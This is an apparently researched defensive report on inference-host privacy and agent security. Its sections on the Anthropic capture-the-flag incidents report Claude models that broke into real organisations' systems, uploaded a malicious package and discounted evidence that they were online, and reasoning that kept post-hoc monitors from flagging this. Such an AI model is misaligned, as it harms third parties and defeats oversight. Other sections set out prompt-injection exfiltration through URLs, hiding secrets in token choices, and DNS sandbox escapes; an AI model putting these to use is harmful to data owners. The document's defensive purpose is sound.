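Suppose the bank from the Bedrock example has committed to spending a certain sum on Azure. Claude usage on Foundry counts towards such commitments, so the finance department asks the developers to move their coding agent there. They change the provider setting and the credentials. The agent still uses Opus 4.8, with the same tools and instructions, and fixes bugs as well as before. But every file it opens now goes through Microsoft to Anthropic. On Bedrock, AWS processed the files and Anthropic received nothing.

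Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, has a configuration field called "inferenceProvider" for this choice. According to Anthropic's documentation, as Sondre quoted it in April, no conversation data reaches Anthropic when the field is set to Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. That statement did not hold for Foundry or a gateway.

Switching hosts within Foundry is a smaller change and even easier to miss. The hosting option appears in a menu labelled "Model version", and by default Foundry uses Azure for any model that can run there. To switch to Hosted on Anthropic, the developer creates another deployment and puts its name in the agent's requests. The address and credentials can stay the same. Anthropic receives the files either way, but after the switch the bank can no longer confine processing to the United States, and Anthropic's commitment to store retained text on Azure no longer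 applies.

Developers may switch away from Azure hosting just to use Fable 5.2, which has no Azure-hosted version. A security team that approves "Claude on Foundry" as a single item would not notice the switch. The team needs to approve the model, hosting option and region together, and to restrict who can create deployments.

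## DeepSeek's models: untrusted weights in a container without network access

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, lets anyone download the weights of its models, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret and so has a say in where Claude runs. Other companies can run DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own machines, or use them through a cloud company, without sending DeepSeek anything. The models are cheap and capable, and many Western businesses want to use them without trusting their developer. Cloud companies therefore run the weights in a container (a closed-off environment that holds a program and the files it needs) with no outbound network access.

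### One model in two places

Suppose the bank's coding agent uses DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025. If the agent calls DeepSeek's own service, every file it opens goes to a Chinese company. DeepSeek's privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026) names the Hangzhou company as data controller, the party legally responsible for how personal data is used. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that European users' data goes directly to servers in China, without passing through a European subsidiary. DeepSeek added the servers' location to its policy in February 2025, after the service had launched in Europe.

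The bank can also get R1 through AWS's Bedrock service. *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* (Campus Technology, March 2025) reported that Bedrock customers could use the model without managing any servers. AWS plans to keep it available until 30 March 2027. On Bedrock, the bank's files go to AWS and DeepSeek receives nothing, so DeepSeek would have no prompts to hand over if a Chinese court ordered it to. DeepSeek also couldn't quietly replace the model with a different version, as any company can on its own service.

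Two committees of the US House of Representatives spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they concluded that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the models on American servers. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, and that one of these models summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

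Moving R1 to Bedrock does not remove the risks that come with any model there, such as an American warrant for whatever data AWS keeps. The weights are the same in both places, so any undesirable behavior from R1's training remains.

### How a download could attack its host

Model weights, including R1's, cannot secretly send data to Beijing or anywhere else. The serving code multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the prompt, and the result is a probability for each possible next token. This arithmetic cannot open a file or a network connection. A model can write a command, but the command does nothing until an agent program runs it. However, a model usually comes with other material, some of which runs as a program.

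Some model file formats can run malicious code when loaded. Python developers have often saved models with pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call almost any function on the machine, so an attacker can add one that runs a shell command while the file loads, before the model processes any prompt. A newer format called safetensors stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so it contains nothing to execute. DeepSeek published R1's weights in this format.

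Some models also come with their own code. If standard software doesn't support a model's design, its developer may supply Python files that carry out the computation. The widely used Transformers library won't run such files unless the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". Users often copy that option from the model's instructions without reading the code it permits. That code has the same access as the rest of the serving code, including access to every prompt in readable form. DeepSeek's release of R1 included such files, but a host doesn't need them because serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang have their own implementations of the model.

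Those serving programs add a further risk that doesn't depend on where the weights come from. They are large, depend on many smaller packages, and have had serious flaws. An attacker could slip malicious code into an update, as happened with the LiteLLM gateway, or exploit a flaw with a specially crafted request.

A careful host therefore takes only the weights, in a safe format, and loads them with software it has reviewed. Network isolation limits the damage if the host missed something in its review.

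### Cutting off the container

SageMaker is AWS's service for running models on machines the customer chooses and configures. Its containers can reach the internet by default, according to Cloudaware's *[SageMaker.5] SageMaker models should have network isolation enabled*, which reproduces one of AWS's security checks. To block this access, the customer sets "EnableNetworkIsolation" to "True" when creating the model. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* states that the containers then "can't make any outbound network calls to any service, including Amazon S3".

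The documentation's mention of S3, Amazon's storage service, matters because a rule that blocked the internet but allowed Amazon's own services would let malicious code copy prompts into a storage bucket that the attacker rents. The AWS page for its Chinese regions also says that the container receives no Amazon credentials, the keys that programs use to identify themselves to other services. Malicious code therefore cannot use the customer's permissions to read a database or start new machines.

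SageMaker software running outside the isolated container downloads the weights and makes them available inside it. The software also passes in each request and collects the response. According to a page on AWS re:Post, AWS's support site, the software sends logs and metrics to AWS's monitoring service too. Data can therefore leave the container, but the code inside cannot control where it goes.

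Bedrock customers don't have to configure any of this. AWS re:Post's *Implementing DeepSeek AI model restrictions across your AWS organization* states that AWS enforces network isolation for Bedrock's serverless models and its Marketplace, so customers' data cannot leave the model containers without authorisation. Customers can also register their own SageMaker endpoint with Bedrock Marketplace, but AWS's *Bring your own endpoint* requires them to turn on isolation first and leave the developer's model files unchanged. Containers from outside companies that sell models for SageMaker through AWS Marketplace also run without network access, and AWS scans them for known vulnerabilities, according to AWS's *Security and intellectual property*.

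| Where R1 or a smaller version of it runs | Who operates it | Outbound access for the serving code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | DeepSeek | DeepSeek decides |
| Bedrock, serverless | AWS | Blocked by AWS |
| Bedrock Marketplace | AWS, on an endpoint in the customer's account | Blocked as a condition of use |
| Bedrock Custom Model Import | AWS | Not covered by AWS's statement on isolation |
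| SageMaker, set up directly | The customer, with AWS's tools | Open unless the customer turns on isolation |
| A rented virtual machine | The customer | Depends on the customer's firewall rules |

AWS's promise for Bedrock covers outbound connections, which *Data protection* does not. The promise is one sentence in a support article by an AWS account manager, and the article doesn't describe how AWS enforces it. Bedrock customers cannot inspect the containers.

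SageMaker customers can check more for themselves. They can read the setting back at any time, or deploy a small test container that tries to contact an outside server and records whether it succeeds. But they can forget to turn the setting on.

### What can leave in a response

An isolated container still has to return responses, and the serving code controls what they contain.

Suppose the bank shares a serving process with an attacker who has opened an ordinary customer account. Malicious code in that process finds an access key in one of the bank's prompts and keeps a copy in memory. The attacker later sends a request containing a prearranged phrase, and the code puts the key in the reply, without the container ever opening an outbound connection. The weights alone could not do this, because they retain nothing between requests.

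If the host scans responses for anything that looks like a key, the code can hide it in the choice of words. At many points in a reply, two tokens would fit about equally well. The code could choose the likelier one to represent a 0 and the other to represent a 1, and the text would still read normally. With an open-weight model, the attacker can run the same weights, work out the two candidates at each position and recover the bits. If every token carried one bit,

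1,000 tokens = 1,000 bits = 125 bytes,

while a 40-character key takes 40 bytes, or 320 bits. A single long answer could hold three such keys. The median reply in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded had 214 tokens, so two of those would be enough for one key. This is an illustration, not an account of a known attack, and real replies would carry less. In program code especially, there is often only one token that fits.

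The best protection is a separate instance, a copy of the serving process that handles only one customer's requests. Stolen data can then appear only in responses to the customer it came from. *Machine Learning*, an e-book about Amazon's services, states that SageMaker runs on machines that customers do not share. AWS's article on DeepSeek doesn't explain whether serverless Bedrock customers share a serving process.

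A host that reuses machines can also erase whatever the last customer left in memory and restart the serving code from a clean copy. This is practical when customers change, but hardly practical after every request, because R1 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). Even at one byte each, the host would have to reload 671 gigabytes every time.

Separate instances don't help if the customer publishes the responses. If the bank's agent answers questions on a public forum, an outsider can collect the answers and look for hidden bits. Malicious code could also write prompts into the logs that SageMaker collects. The logs stay in the bank's account, but more of its employees might be able to read them.

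### Agents that follow an attacker's instructions

A model may be unsafe to use in an agent even if the code that serves it is trustworthy. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI ran the downloaded DeepSeek weights itself rather than calling the company's service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The results therefore apply to the kind of installation a cautious company would choose.

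One part of the evaluation measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to divert an agent from its task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

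Network isolation would not have prevented any of this, because the malicious instruction arrives in an ordinary prompt and the agent program runs the tools outside the container.

NIST's announcement doesn't give the rates behind the "twelve times" ratio. If an American model obeyed one attack in 1,000, a model 12 times worse would obey 12 in 1,000, which some businesses might tolerate. But the gap was probably much larger in at least one test. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts, while the leading US model produced none.

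The announcement is also openly political. In it, the US Commerce Secretary says that "American AI dominates" and calls reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This political language is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

American models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were far harder to hijack than others. Attacks that worked on the harder models tended to work on the easier ones too, but not the reverse.

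R1 and V3.1 are now old, and tests of newer Chinese models are more mixed. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost in April but did not publish a hijacking result. In July it tested GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that kept refining its attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, but not as long as the closed American ones.

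CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra safety systems switched on, and the open models without any. That is a reasonable comparison for a buyer, because downloaded weights don't come with a safety system. But some of the American models' advantage may come from those systems, and a company could add something similar around an open model.

The most detailed test of a recent DeepSeek model comes from a laboratory at Tencent, another Chinese technology company. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek's own agent program with its V4 Flash model 14,560 times. They planted instructions in web pages, emails, documents and other material, and gave the agent simulated tools that recorded attempted payments and emails without carrying them out. By their rule-based scoring, 5.6 percent of the attacks succeeded completely.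 The rate was 2.5 percent, as scored by an AI judge, where success required a sensitive action and not just a particular phrase in the answer.

These are much lower than the 48 percent reported for V3.1, but the attacks were different, and Ying and colleagues tested no American model for comparison. The rate also varied greatly with the attacker's method. Instructions written in invisible Unicode characters never worked when the agent received the material as plain text, but succeeded in 25.5 percent of runs when they were inside a file. And a low rate is little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts at 2.5 percent each, the chance of at least one success is

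1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

*Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested four models against a different attack, which works through the resources an agent relies on for its task. With the agent program and tools unchanged, the attack succeeded 89.6 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the highest rate of the four, and 84.1 percent against DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other American model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a lower rate than either. The figure of 12 therefore describes particular models and attacks from 2025 and isn't a reliable guide to DeepSeek's current models. A company choosing a model in late 2026 would do better to test the exact version it plans to use, with its own agent program and attacks designed for that model.

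### Insecure code after political words

A coding agent can also do harm without any attacker, by writing code with security holes. The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words in a prompt made R1 more likely to write such code. Like CAISI, it used the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks. Before each one, the researchers told the model that it was writing code for some organisation, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 versions of this introduction, including one that mentioned no organisation, and ran every combination five times:

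50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts for each model.

Another AI model then graded the code for security. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when no organisation was mentioned, and 27.2 percent of the time when the introduction mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", but it is 43 percent, or about eight percentage points. The researchers also found that R1's code was significantly less secure after mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

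In a follow-up, they asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. It produced sign-up forms and an administrators' page but no working login check, so anyone could open the page and see users' data. The website it wrote for a football fan club also had some flaws, but much less serious ones. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. Sometimes it planned the whole answer in its reasoning before declining. There was no outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

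CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone's code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which then affected unrelated work. That is plausible, but CrowdStrike acknowledges that it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

The statistics are weaker than the headline suggests. Each introduction produced only 250 answers, from 50 tasks run five times each. If those answers are independent, the gap between 19 and 27.2 percent is about 2.2 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one of 35 comparisons. With 120 introductions compared with the plain one, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising even if the words had no effect. The findings for a word such as "Tibet" may be firmer because it appears in several introductions,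 but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the tests behind them. The researchers checked the AI grader against a human on only 85 answers, where it identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. The refusals are more convincing because 45 percent is a large effect and the American and European models almost always complied.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on DeepSeek's V4 models. For most companies the 19 percent matters more, because it applies to every customer, whatever the prompt mentions. Reviewing and testing the agent's code before using it gives some protection against both problems. Network isolation has no effect on either, because the insecure code leaves the container as a normal response and ends up in the company's software.

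A company also has to know which model it is using before it can test for such behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that businesses can adapt and rename a downloaded model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. IANS gives an example from the committees' investigation. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer recognised the original.

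## An isolated model inside a connected agent

Isolating the model's server from the network restricts the serving code but not the agent program, which runs somewhere else, usually with its own internet connection and credentials.

### A theft that breaks no promise

Suppose the bank has a second agent, which prepares staff for meetings with business customers. The agent's model runs on an inference host's hardware, which keeps the host's staff from reading prompts. The model's container has no outbound access, and the host has promised zero data retention. An employee asks the agent for a briefing on a wholesaler.

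1. The model asks for the wholesaler's record. The agent program queries the customer database and adds the result to the conversation. It includes a contact's phone number, the account balance and the credit limit.
2. The model asks to see the wholesaler's website, so the agent program downloads the page and adds that too. Somebody has planted a paragraph on the page, in text that visitors won't notice, telling AI assistants to report the customer's details to another address.
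3. The model follows the planted paragraph. Its next reply is a request to open a web page whose address contains the phone number, balance and credit limit.
4. The agent program opens that address as it would any other. The attacker's server records the address and returns an empty page.
5. The model writes the briefing. The employee reads it and notices nothing wrong.

The data leaves in step 4 because opening a page sends its full address to the server that answers. Every guarantee about the model's server held throughout:

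| Guarantee | What happened during the theft |
|---|---|
| The container has no outbound access | It received requests and returned replies, as designed |
| The host's staff cannot read prompts | Nobody at the host read anything |
| The host retains no data | It stored nothing |
| TLS encrypts the traffic | It encrypted every connection to the host |

An audit of the host would find nothing wrong, because the bank's own agent program sent the data from the bank's network. The attacker also didn't need malicious serving code, unlike in the earlier example of a key hidden in a reply.

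Attacks of this kind have worked on real products. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. PromptArmor, a security firm, tried something similar on a sales agent built with OpenAI's Agent Builder. Its researchers claimed in an enquiry form to be a partner under a confidentiality agreement, so that the agent would include customer records in its ordinary outreach email.

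A more resistant model would make the theft less likely, and CAISI's tests found large differences between models. But *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that no language model can reliably distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted input. The bank therefore needs controls that still work when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

### Changing one control at a time

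The theft requires one agent to have private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three would stop the theft, but each is difficult to remove completely.

An outbound allow-list names the hosts that an agent may contact, and a firewall or sandbox blocks the rest. If the attacker's server isn't on the list, step 4 fails even though the model has followed the planted text. This is probably the strongest single control for an agent that needs only a few known hosts. It works less well for the briefing agent, because the bank would have to add every customer's website, and the attacker may control the wholesaler's site.

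An agent can also send data through a listed host to outsiders who have accounts there, just as it can send files to a stranger's bucket on Amazon's storage service. Anthropic warns about this in its documentation for Claude Desktop, an app that companies can connect to an inference host of their choice. Email has the same weakness, since the bank's mail server would have to be on the list and the planted paragraph could contain instructions to send an email instead of a web request.

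According to the same documentation, a list can cover less than an administrator expects. When Claude Desktop's agent for office tasks fetches a page directly, the app checks the address against the list and refuses every fetch if the list is empty. In coding sessions, the list only marks sites the agent may fetch without asking. It doesn't block other sites, and in the default mode the agent fetches those without asking too. The list restricts shell commands where Claude Code's sandbox is running. On Windows, shell commands run outside the sandbox and can reach any host the company's network allows, so a bank with Windows laptops also needs to enforce the list at its network firewall.

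Anthropic says that a sandbox must restrict both file access and network connections, because an agent with unrestricted access to files could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

The bank could instead keep untrusted text away from the agent. If the briefing agent never opens web pages, the planted paragraph never reaches the model. But a customer database also contains text that customers typed, such as complaints and delivery notes, and PromptArmor's text arrived through an ordinary form. It would be more practical to have a separate agent, with no access to customer data, read the web and return only fixed fields such as the number of employees. If that agent returns a free-text summary, the summary may include the planted instruction.

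Another defense is to keep secrets out of the conversation. The briefing may need the wholesaler's industry and size but not its balance, and an attacker cannot use the agent to steal a balance it never receives. The agent program can also keep the database password from the model and add it to each query the model has written. The model then cannot reveal the password, but planted text could still make it request other customers' records. If the password opens 40,000 records, a single web page puts all of them at risk, while a temporary credential that opens only the wholesaler's record limits the risk to that record.

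Finally, the bank could require human approval before step 4. An employee who sees a customer's phone number in an unfamiliar web address may well refuse. But the data could be encoded to look like the random characters at the end of many ordinary addresses. People also become careless when they are asked repeatedly, and an agent that asked before every tool request could interrupt its user dozens of times in one session.

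Approval also requires somebody to be present, and PromptArmor observes that people build these workflows so they don't have to be involved. When a scheduled office task runs with automatic approval in Claude Desktop, the app sensibly declines any call to a web tool that the user has set to "Always ask" and continues without that step.

For the briefing agent, the temporary credential is probably the best control to start with, because it limits the loss if the other controls fail, and it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

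### Tools that run at the host

An allow-list on the bank's network restricts the agent's tools only if they run on the bank's machines, and some inference hosts run tools on their own servers. For example, the agent program may include web search in the list of tools it sends with a request. If the model outputs a search call, the host's software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input before the bank receives any reply. The model's container can stay isolated throughout because a different machine at the host makes the connection.

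Web tools that run on the inference host can bypass the bank's allow-list. Suppose the firewall lets the agent's machine contact only that host. If a developer turns on the host's web-fetch tool, the agent can still retrieve pages from elsewhere, and the bank's network logs will show only the usual encrypted traffic to the host. Anthropic states in its Claude Desktop documentation that a company's allow-list does not apply to searches that run at the host.

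Anthropic's documentation lists these tools for Claude on the three large clouds:

| Tool at the host | What can leave | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The search query | No | Yes | Yes |
| Web fetch | The page's address | No | No | Yes |
| Code execution | Nothing directly, because its container has no internet access | No | No | Only with Hosted on Anthropic |
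| Remote connectors | Whatever the model passes to the connector | No | No | Only with Hosted on Anthropic |

If the bank moved an agent from Bedrock to Foundry, its developers could therefore open new outbound routes by adding a few lines to a request. Doing so might also weaken the bank's zero data retention, because neither feature is eligible for it, according to Anthropic's *Code execution tool* and *MCP connector*.

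Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warns customers not to use the tool where Claude handles untrusted text alongside sensitive data. The tool opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in a user's message or in search results. This is a good rule because it doesn't rely on the model's judgement. If the model composed a new address containing the wholesaler's balance, the tool would not open it, so the theft would fail at step 4.

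The rule had a gap, however, because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had built a site that exploited this to get Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed that ability, but it acknowledges some remaining risk and suggests that customers limit the tool to known safe domains or turn it off.

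Remote connectors let a model use another company's service, such as a calendar or a sales database. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI warns in its developer documentation that a malicious MCP server can steal anything that enters the model's context. The code sample beside the warning sets approval to "never". That is reasonable for the sample's server, which provides OpenAI's own documentation, but developers may copy the setting with the rest of the code.

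A connector can leak data even if its operator is honest. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* explains that ChatGPT's connectors share one trust boundary, so the agent can send data from one source to another. An attacker could plant text in a shared document that makes the agent include data from the user's mailbox in a query to an outside service.

### A sandbox that could look up names

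Code execution looks like the safest host-side tool because its container has no internet access. However, AWS made a similar promise about its own tool, and two security companies found that the promise was false.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for building and running agents, includes a code interpreter. The interpreter runs programs that an agent's model has written, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It is separate from the containers that run Bedrock's models. AWS described the interpreter's "sandbox" mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access", but BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in the sandbox could still look up public domain names.

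Before connecting to a website, a program looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Name servers pass the query along until it reaches the server responsible for that domain, which an attacker may control. The program can send information out in the name it looks up and receive information in the address that comes back. A program that can only look up names can therefore still exchange messages with an outsider.

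BeyondTrust used such lookups to control a sandbox from outside and copy files from a test storage bucket. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same gap. An attacker would first have to get code into the interpreter, which might be possible through prompt injection or a malicious update to one of its more than 270 bundled software packages.

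The damage would depend on the interpreter's permissions. Unit 42 observes that customers who trust the word "sandbox" often give a sandboxed interpreter permissions they would never give to one with open internet access. AWS's starter toolkit encouraged this with a default role that, according to BeyondTrust, could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and had full access to its stored passwords and keys.

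AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's finding in September 2025, three days after receiving the report. It released a fix on 1 November but had withdrawn it by 17 November. In December, AWS told BeyondTrust that it would change the description of sandbox mode instead. It rated the problem's severity 7.5 out of 10 and gave the researcher a $100 gift card for its merchandise shop. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected" and that the sandbox needed name lookups to reach Amazon's S3 storage. In its documentation, AWS now promises only "limited external network access to AWS services".

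BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route on 15 April. AWS's explanation had never been fully convincing, because a sandbox needs to look up only Amazon's addresses to use S3.

Gebala retested the service on 26 April (*AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026). The sandbox no longer resolved the outside names that Gebala tried, and of the AWS services tested, it could connect only to S3. But outside names still resolved in VPC mode, which runs the interpreter in the customer's private network and which AWS had recommended for complete isolation. Amazon's name server answered lookups from inside Gebala's network even though that network had no route to the internet. The lookups stopped working when Gebala added a DNS firewall, a filter that AWS had told Unit 42 was available to customers.

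AWS's *Network architecture*, which describes a sample agent system, notes that a DNS firewall doesn't stop a program from connecting directly to an IP address. A customer therefore has to restrict both DNS lookups and connections.

### Closed test environments with an open connection

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems from environments that were supposed to be offline. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, described the first three. Anthropic added the fourth in a September assessment.

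All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Each model read in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic ran the models without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, as is normal in such tests.

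In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

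Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs but missed some others that also had internet access, so Anthropic did not find the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic found no other cases as serious.

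Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July it said that checking every internet path before the exercises began would have helped reveal the error sooner.

Telling the models in their instructions that they had no internet access gave no protection, and it may have made matters worse by giving them a reason to treat real systems as simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that explanation. By September it had concluded that the models had also shown bias in discounting evidence that they were online, and had acted recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent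 for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better instructions might reduce such behaviour, but they are a poor substitute for closing the connection.

Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions during a run, reliably caught the behaviour. A log of network connections would also have recorded the traffic to PyPI, regardless of the model's reasoning.

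Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything. But the same configuration error could leave a company's agent online while its administrators believe it is offline, and a planted instruction could then make the agent send data out.

A company that relies on isolation should therefore test it from inside the finished environment before giving the agent any real data. The test should cover name lookups, direct connections to numerical addresses and every service that the agent is allowed to reach. The company should also check whether any traffic arrives at an outside server, because an error message inside the sandbox doesn't prove that nothing got out. In BeyondTrust's first experiment, the command inside the sandbox appeared to fail, although the lookup had already reached BeyondTrust's server.

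One test is not enough, because the host may later change the system. A customer who tested AgentCore in early November 2025 might have found the gap closed, only for AWS to reopen it within weeks.

Even regular testing would not have prevented every incident of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking for open connections beforehand would probably have found nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so there was no isolation to test.

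### What an isolated server still prevents

Isolating the model's server protects against malicious serving code. Such code could do much more damage than a planted web page because it receives every prompt sent to the server, while the page affects only the agents that read it. If the bank had 200 agents using the same server, malicious code with an open connection could copy all their traffic to an outsider as it arrived. In an isolated container, the code could send data out only through its replies to the agents.

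Controls on the agent cannot replace protection at the host. Forough and colleagues point out that prompt filters and tool sandboxes run in software, which a cloud operator with enough control over the machine can bypass. A dishonest operator could read the wholesaler's record from the server's memory without any tool request, so the bank's allow-list would not prevent it. Hardware that keeps the host from reading prompts is meant to prevent this.

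AgenTEE, a system by Abdollahi and colleagues, extends that protection to the agent by running the agent program, the model and third-party applications in separate protected virtual machines on the user's device. This added less than 5.15 percent to the running time on prototype hardware. A malicious application cannot read the agent's memory, but it can still receive whatever the agent sends it.

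Besides hiding a key in those replies, malicious serving code can insert a tool request, as a malicious gateway can, asking the agent program to upload a file. The data would then leave over the bank's own connection, as it did in the theft. An allow-list on the agent would block an upload to an unlisted host whether the request came from malicious serving code or from a planted paragraph. Server isolation is much more effective if the bank also restricts where the agent can send data.

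## Two million prompts with planted secrets: a test of privacy promises

A company can test its own sandbox, but it can't inspect an inference host's data centre to see who reads its prompts. Dragos, an American industrial security company, found an indirect way to check. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique planted secrets, and the researchers watched for anyone using them.

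On 19 November, HD Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the team had found breaches at three inference hosts, theft of prompts, and services that ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

### How the bait worked

Security researchers call a planted secret like this a canary token. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), Dragos used links, domain names and AWS keys that no legitimate system would have reason to use. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Dragos* that some of the planted secrets were passwords.

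Each secret went into one prompt and existed nowhere else outside Dragos. If somebody logged in with a key, Dragos could look up the prompt that had contained it, the model and gateway that prompt went to, and its privacy setting.

One match doesn't show where on the path the prompt was read, so locating a leak takes many prompts. Suppose a stranger uses a key that was sent through a gateway to host A. Either company could have leaked it. But if strangers use most of the keys sent to host A and none of the dozens sent through the same gateway to hosts B and C, the leak is almost certainly at host A.

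The team also mapped the paths, using what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines a message passes through on the internet. Each of Dragos's requests included the address of an image on a Dragos server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. Slightly malformed requests revealed more, because each gateway wrapped its own error message around the one from the next machine. Of about 2,000 paths, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) mentions one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

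### What an alarm proves

A used key is very strong evidence of a leak, because nobody guesses a 40-character key and a spam filter wouldn't log in to AWS and list the storage buckets. A leak at Dragos could also set off an alarm, but in the largest breach, the stolen keys had all been sent to one host during a few short windows. A thief with Dragos's list would presumably have used keys sent to many other hosts on other dates.

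An opened link is weaker evidence, because a host may check links for malware, or a model with a web tool may open one to answer the question. The delay before the visit helps distinguish these cases from snooping. A visit two seconds after the request could be part of answering it, but a visit several days later means someone kept at least the link.

The test cannot detect a reader who copies a prompt and does nothing visible with it. An intelligence service might store the text, or a company might train a model on it, without using any of the keys. Ordinary thieves act sooner. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) describes a separate trap that used AWS keys planted in files on decoy web servers. One operator stole 53 keys over six days and tried each on Amazon Bedrock within ten seconds of stealing it.

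With enough bait, even a cautious thief may set off an alarm. Suppose an intruder copies everything but tries only one key in 100. If Dragos sends 30 keys through that host, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent,

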